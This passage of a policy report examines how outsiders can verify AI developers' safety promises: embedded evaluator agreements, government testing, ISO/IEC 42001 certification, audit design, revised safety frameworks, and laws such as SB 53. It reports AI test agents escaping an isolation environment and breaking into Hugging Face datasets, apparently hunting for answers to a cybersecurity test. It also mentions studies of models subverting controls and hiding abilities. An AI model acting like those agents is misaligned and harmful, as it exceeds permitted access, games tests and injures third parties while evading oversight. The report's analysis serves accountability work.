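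Readers can see from the table how much they are taking on trust. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. No second team has seen this evidence, and one might have interpreted it differently.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules on access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

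Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, will help monitor and debug a training run. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work.

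Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but may not publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

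The restriction on internal models keeps the public from seeing the stage of development that Apollo considers most neglected. If Transluce found that an unreleased model lied to its testers, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

Under a term of Apollo's agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

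| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like", with company equipment and workspace | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | No veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
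| METR at OpenAI | Versions of one model during training, with its test and monitoring records | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact and ask for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Whether OpenAI's tests detect bad behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

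Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of the promise. Still, OpenAI's agreements define the questions to be tested more specifically than the phrase "employee-like access" does. Apollo will test four stated claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single logged attempt would refute.

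### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, also test models by agreement with the companies. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. In late 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on the models' abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes, and that outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

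Government testers have some advantages over a non-profit. They can consult colleagues with classified knowledge of weapons, and they don't need a company's money or goodwill to survive. They may share what they learn with other officials without publishing it, which is appropriate for dangerous findings but leaves the public with little information.

However, testing what a model can do is different from auditing whether a company keeps its promises. A government tester might find that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and the company might then add a filter. A test before release cannot show whether that filter is running for every customer six months later. Both institutes also depend on developers agreeing to take part, as does the US vetting scheme of June 2026.

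The government and private testers are not fully independent of each other. METR lists the AI Security Institute as a partner and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This cooperation spreads scarce skills, but it also means several checks could use the same mistaken method.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already buy a more conventional outside check, certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier reviews the documents describing this system, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

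The certifier looks for things such as an AI policy approved by senior management, named people responsible for risks, a repeatable way of assessing those risks, and a process for judging how a system could affect individuals and society. It also checks that the company audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company states which apply and justifies leaving out the rest.

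None of this requires the certifier to test a model for dangerous abilities. Under the standard, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer lets a safeguard against weapons questions fail once in 1,000 attempts, and another accepts one failure in 20, a rate 50 times as high. Both could hold valid certificates if they documented their decisions, measured the failure rates and acted when the rates exceeded their limits.

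The certificate also applies only to the part of the organisation named in its scope, which may be a single product line. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, and it has released several generations of models since. Auditors check each year whether the management system still works, but they do not pass or fail each new model.

A certificate is still useful to someone doing a deeper audit, because it suggests that the company assigns responsibilities and keeps dated records. Without records, an auditor has little to examine except people's memories.

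### What an audit needs

The four questions about whether a promise is verifiable correspond to four requirements for an audit. An audit needs a criterion agreed in advance and access to the records, systems and people that could reveal a failure. It also needs an auditor who won't lose income over an unwelcome finding, and a published result with enough of the reasoning for outsiders to judge it.

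METR had good access when it studied research speed at Anthropic, and its finding was published. But the study was more an assessment than an audit, because it addressed how fast research was moving instead of testing the company against a criterion. In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, auditors check internal records against a clear criterion, but the public usually sees only the certificate.

The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum internal standards are due. An auditor who starts in January would therefore have to judge the company against its existing safety framework or the accord's own loose test. The accord and its timetable also do not set rules for auditors' access, payment or publication.

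Some companies may count arrangements they already have toward meeting the accord. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its four assessors as a way to meet it. These arrangements may satisfy the accord's wording, which allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. But the accord's controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as well as alignment, and OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. If OpenAI hired nobody else, outsiders would check only part of what it promised to control.

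### One claim followed through the records

Suppose a company claims that in 2026 "no model above our threshold was released without the stated safeguards", and an auditor has to decide whether this is true.

The auditor first establishes which threshold applied to each model. This requires every version of the safety framework in force during the year, with the date and approval of each change. If the company loosened its threshold in June, a model released in May still has to meet the stricter version. The auditor also has to settle what "released" means, because a model that 3,000 employees use every day may not count as released.

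The auditor next needs a complete list of models. The company can supply its register, but the register might omit the one model that matters, so the auditor can compare it with records of computing use. If those records show 40 large training runs and the register lists 38 models, someone has to account for the other two runs. They may have been failed experiments, which would leave their own traces.

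To find out which models were above the threshold, the auditor needs the raw test results, the prompts and tools the testers used, and a record of any runs they abandoned. Each released model's digital fingerprint should match that of the version tested. If it doesn't, the company may have released a different model from the one it tested, perhaps after further training. The auditor should also repeat some of the tests.

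Even an auditor with good access may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private report and extensive internal data, and still would not make a stronger claim than "plausible". A good framework would specify what the company must do when an auditor can't tell.

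The auditor then checks that the safeguards were running. A filter may work in the company's own app but be missing when customers reach the same model through a cloud provider, so the auditor needs the settings and logs for each route. If a filter was off for 1% of the hours in a three-month period, checking 50 random hours of logs would miss the fault about 60% of the time. The auditor would have to check about 300 hours to have a 95% chance of catching it.

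Finally, outside reviewers can check the records of the release decision for who approved it, when, what evidence they had, and whether anyone granted an exemption. If the safeguard tests finished on Thursday but the approval dates from Tuesday, the company approved the release without the full results, even if the model later passed. Interviews help because people who objected may not have done so in writing.

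An honest auditor would report which of these steps relied on the company's word. At AAL-1, that might include the list of models. If so, the auditor could confirm only that no model *the company disclosed* was released without its safeguards, which is narrower than the claim.

### Secrecy, security, staffing and payment

Companies object that an audit exposes trade secrets. Anthropic raised a similar objection when Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full text of METR's redacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026) said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the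 information did not justify keeping it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, and the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues makes a similar one. The public would read a redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full version. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR similarly sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Under the Anthropic arrangement, no one other than Anthropic decides whether a particular cut was necessary. Transluce can at least take a disagreement over redactions to OpenAI's board committee.

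Outsiders with access also give hackers another target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company equipment, but this gives each company control over its evaluators' tools. OpenAI also has the right to screen Transluce's staff on security grounds, which gives it some say over who examines it.

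There are also too few qualified people. METR's eleven-week study used fewer than three full-time staff on a single risk at a single company, and METR is now working inside OpenAI as well. All six signatories of the accord need an outside auditor by the same day. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by speciality and letting several organisations share one audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. None of this could be ready by January, so some of the first audit firms may know how to inspect a management system but little about testing a model.

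The objection to companies paying their own auditors has the clearest evidence. The Gujarat trial found that auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them. METR and Transluce avoid the simplest form of this problem by refusing the companies' money. METR seeks donations instead, and estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). Few commercial auditors could work for nothing, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying them.

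An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's survey and its doubts about the threshold are evidence against the idea that it protects the company. But in both reviews it agreed that the risk was low, so neither finding gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model.

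Gyges's other complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic can take back any authority METR has there. Disclosing friendships or changing the source of funds wouldn't change that, but a law requiring access would. A contract that ran for a fixed term regardless of what the evaluator found would also help, though to a lesser degree.

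## What happened when commitments came under pressure

In spring 2025, reporters accused Google of breaking its summit pledge. They didn't need internal records, because the evidence was a document missing from a website. Later disputes were about conduct inside companies, which outsiders usually learned of only when a company disclosed it or a victim complained.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

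Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. Google answered that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. By then it had opened the model to free users of its chatbot. It published a short report in mid-April, but took more than a month to publish detailed information on its safety tests.

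In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers also objected that Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that several outside groups had tested the model, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

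The lawmakers had a stronger case on the purpose of the pledge than on its wording. Neither the White House list nor the Seoul text sets a date for reports on new models. The Seoul text also doesn't require a company to name its testers or to let a British agency test first. Google could therefore publish five weeks late and still argue that it had kept the pledge.

Some people who follow these pledges closely thought the critics had picked the wrong date, since a company's staff may use a dangerous model long before the public does. That is a fair criticism of the pledge, but people still started using the model in March with no report on its limits. Google faced no penalty. The publicity may have led it to publish the report sooner, although it had already said that one was coming.

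### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first, which the Seoul commitments permit if the company does so publicly.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The people who devised such policies hoped the prospect of a pause would push companies to build the safeguards in time.

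In two 2025 revisions, Anthropic retained that promise but changed its details. In March, it divided some of its thresholds more finely. In May, it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights. Eight days after that change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

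Version 3.0, from February 2026, went much further. It drops the firm promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix about competitors contains a weaker promise, which depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of them. The company's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and everyone may be less safe. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the highest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers.

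Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds risk reports, rules for outside reviews of them and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic presented as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These have had some effect, since METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by reviewing one of the risk reports. The new version makes Anthropic's reasoning easier to check but constrains its conduct less than the previous version did.

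Anthropic's argument about rivals is plausible, but the company had rivals in 2023 too. By 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds, so a pause would have hurt it more. The Seoul commitments should have eased this problem, because Anthropic's main competitors had also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. Anthropic's reasoning implies that it did not count on them to keep that promise.

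Until OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it would release no model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for "high risk" models is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new labels describe what a model could do without them. The clause about rivals does loosen the commitment, although OpenAI attached conditions, including a promise to publicly acknowledge any use of it.

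OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, an area where its recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It said it would rely instead on monitoring and on terms of service that restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. At the same time, it added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI explained the changes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for showing that safeguards reduce them enough.

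Sixteen months later, OpenAI was rewriting the document again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was making changes because an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into an outside company. Under the 2025 framework, a model with critical abilities needs safeguards during development as well as at release. The rewrite could tighten the rules in response to the break-in, or adjust them to suit a model OpenAI had already built.

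Outsiders can find out which clauses changed by comparing the texts, as they did with the earlier revisions. Anthropic makes this easy by posting copies with the changes marked. Because the texts were public, critics could quickly identify the weaker clauses, but they could not restore the old ones.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Other developers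 disclosed intrusions by their own models that summer.

The summit pledges had encouraged this kind of testing. The 2023 White House list included testing models for hacking skills, and the Seoul text included broader red-teaming for severe and novel threats. Neither specified how to contain a model during testing, so a company could carry out the promised test and endanger a third party in the process.

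The industry also had newer guidance. On 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI announced the break-in, the Forum published the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It separates three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing is a continuing, voluntary exchange of warnings and lessons.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it.
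- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

The paper sensibly advises companies to prepare response plans, rehearse how staff will raise an alarm and establish contacts with outside parties in advance. This advice covers what happens after someone has identified an incident, but the first failure at OpenAI was that nobody identified the incident in time. The paper's only comment on detection is that companies may benefit from pairing automated monitoring with manual reviews.

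The Forum's sharing agreement was also a poor fit for the July attack. A warning that test agents could escape might fall under the agreement's category for dangerous capabilities, which includes hacking and autonomy. But only the Forum's six members were sharing information in the pilot. The victim, Hugging Face, was not one of them, so the agreement gave it no direct channel.

Nobody outside the Forum can tell whether members warned one another before or after the attack. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already found it unclear how members were using the agreement. The Forum's May paper reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but describes none of them. The Forum could provide much better evidence, without revealing technical details, by publishing the dates on which members sent warnings and others acted on them.

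Some of the paper's recommendations would also protect companies from scrutiny. It warns against sharing schemes that trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also says voluntary channels generally suit near-misses and early warnings better than compulsory reports. Aviation experts make similar arguments for confidential reporting. But a regulator could do the most good in the months before a serious incident, and under this advice it might hear nothing until after the harm had occurred.

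### Which breaches become known

These cases are a biased sample because broken promises to publish something are easier to detect than broken promises about internal conduct. Reporters noticed Google's missing document within about two weeks, while OpenAI itself missed hundreds of agents attacking another company. If companies broke ten promises of each kind, and outsiders discovered nine of the first and one of the second, anyone counting news stories would wrongly conclude that companies break publication promises nine times as often.

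Companies rarely make the news for keeping their promises. A company that delays a model for three weeks to repair a filter may never mention it, so nobody can calculate the share of promises that companies keep. Nobody can count the intrusions that the Forum's warnings may have prevented, either.

Disclosing incidents can also make a company look worse than its rivals. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If so, the public knew of at most a third of them. A developer that disclosed nothing and faced no subpoena would appear to have had no such incidents.

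### Deception law and the California suit

A company that falsely advertises its safety practices may break consumer law, even if its safety commitments are voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. Evidence could disprove a factual claim such as "We test our models in isolated environments", but "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to disprove. Promises about the future are harder to challenge than statements about current practice, because a company may honestly change its plans.

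The FTC opened inquiries into AI companies in 2026. An inquiry can force a company to hand over records, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company violates the order.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further by opening an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

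The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances of strict controls and constant oversight during experiments, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so a company that had never signed a pledge could face it too.

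OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of related profits, and to penalize each of the two defendants up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. The total would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The combined maximum would be $200,000 for forty misleading statements, but $5 billion if the court instead counted each of a million misled customers.

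The investigation has already provided a kind of verification by producing the figure of more than 80 incidents. But the attorney general's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Even a state with legal powers may struggle to get the records an auditor would need to begin work.

### Laws that require a company to follow its own framework

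California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn a central part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty. Both place their heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it | Publish a framework, put it into practice and adhere to it |
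| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The California penalty applies when a company fails to follow its own framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. Lawmakers had cut the act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

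SB 53 also fixes some of the gaps that the earlier disputes exposed. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Google would have had a clear deadline for Gemini 2.5 Pro if the law had existed and covered the model. However, "deploy" excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company might argue that an experimental release is exempt. That argument would be weak if anyone could use the model for free.

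A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. People who have seen a breach can reveal it more safely because employees get legal protection for reporting dangers and, according to National Law Review, large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

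The law is much weaker on incidents like the one in July. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. But the definition mostly requires physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than $1 billion in damage from a single event. An AI agent's theft of a few datasets would be far below that threshold. The incident might still qualify if the agent deceived its developer to escape controls and so materially raised the risk of catastrophe, but not if the test was designed to bring out that deception. The title page of California's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

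The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been unclear. The Midas Project could make its case from published documents, but only the attorney general can take such a case to court.

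The fines may also be too small to change a large company's decisions. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. If delaying a launch would cost $20 million, paying the fine for one violation would cost less than waiting, even if the company were certain to be caught, leaving aside damage to its reputation.

Neither statute sets the level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer writes its own thresholds, and under SB 53 it can loosen them if it publishes its reasons. Making a framework binding may therefore encourage companies to put less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". If courts treat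 only the newer document as the framework the law requires, OpenAI might breach those extra practices without facing an SB 53 penalty.

SB 53 also gives the forums' work some legal force. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The Frontier Model Forum writes recommendations that could count as such practices. If a company's framework promises to follow one, California can enforce that promise, even though only a few firms agreed on the recommendation, in private. The company can still choose a weak recommendation, or explain that it has adopted none.
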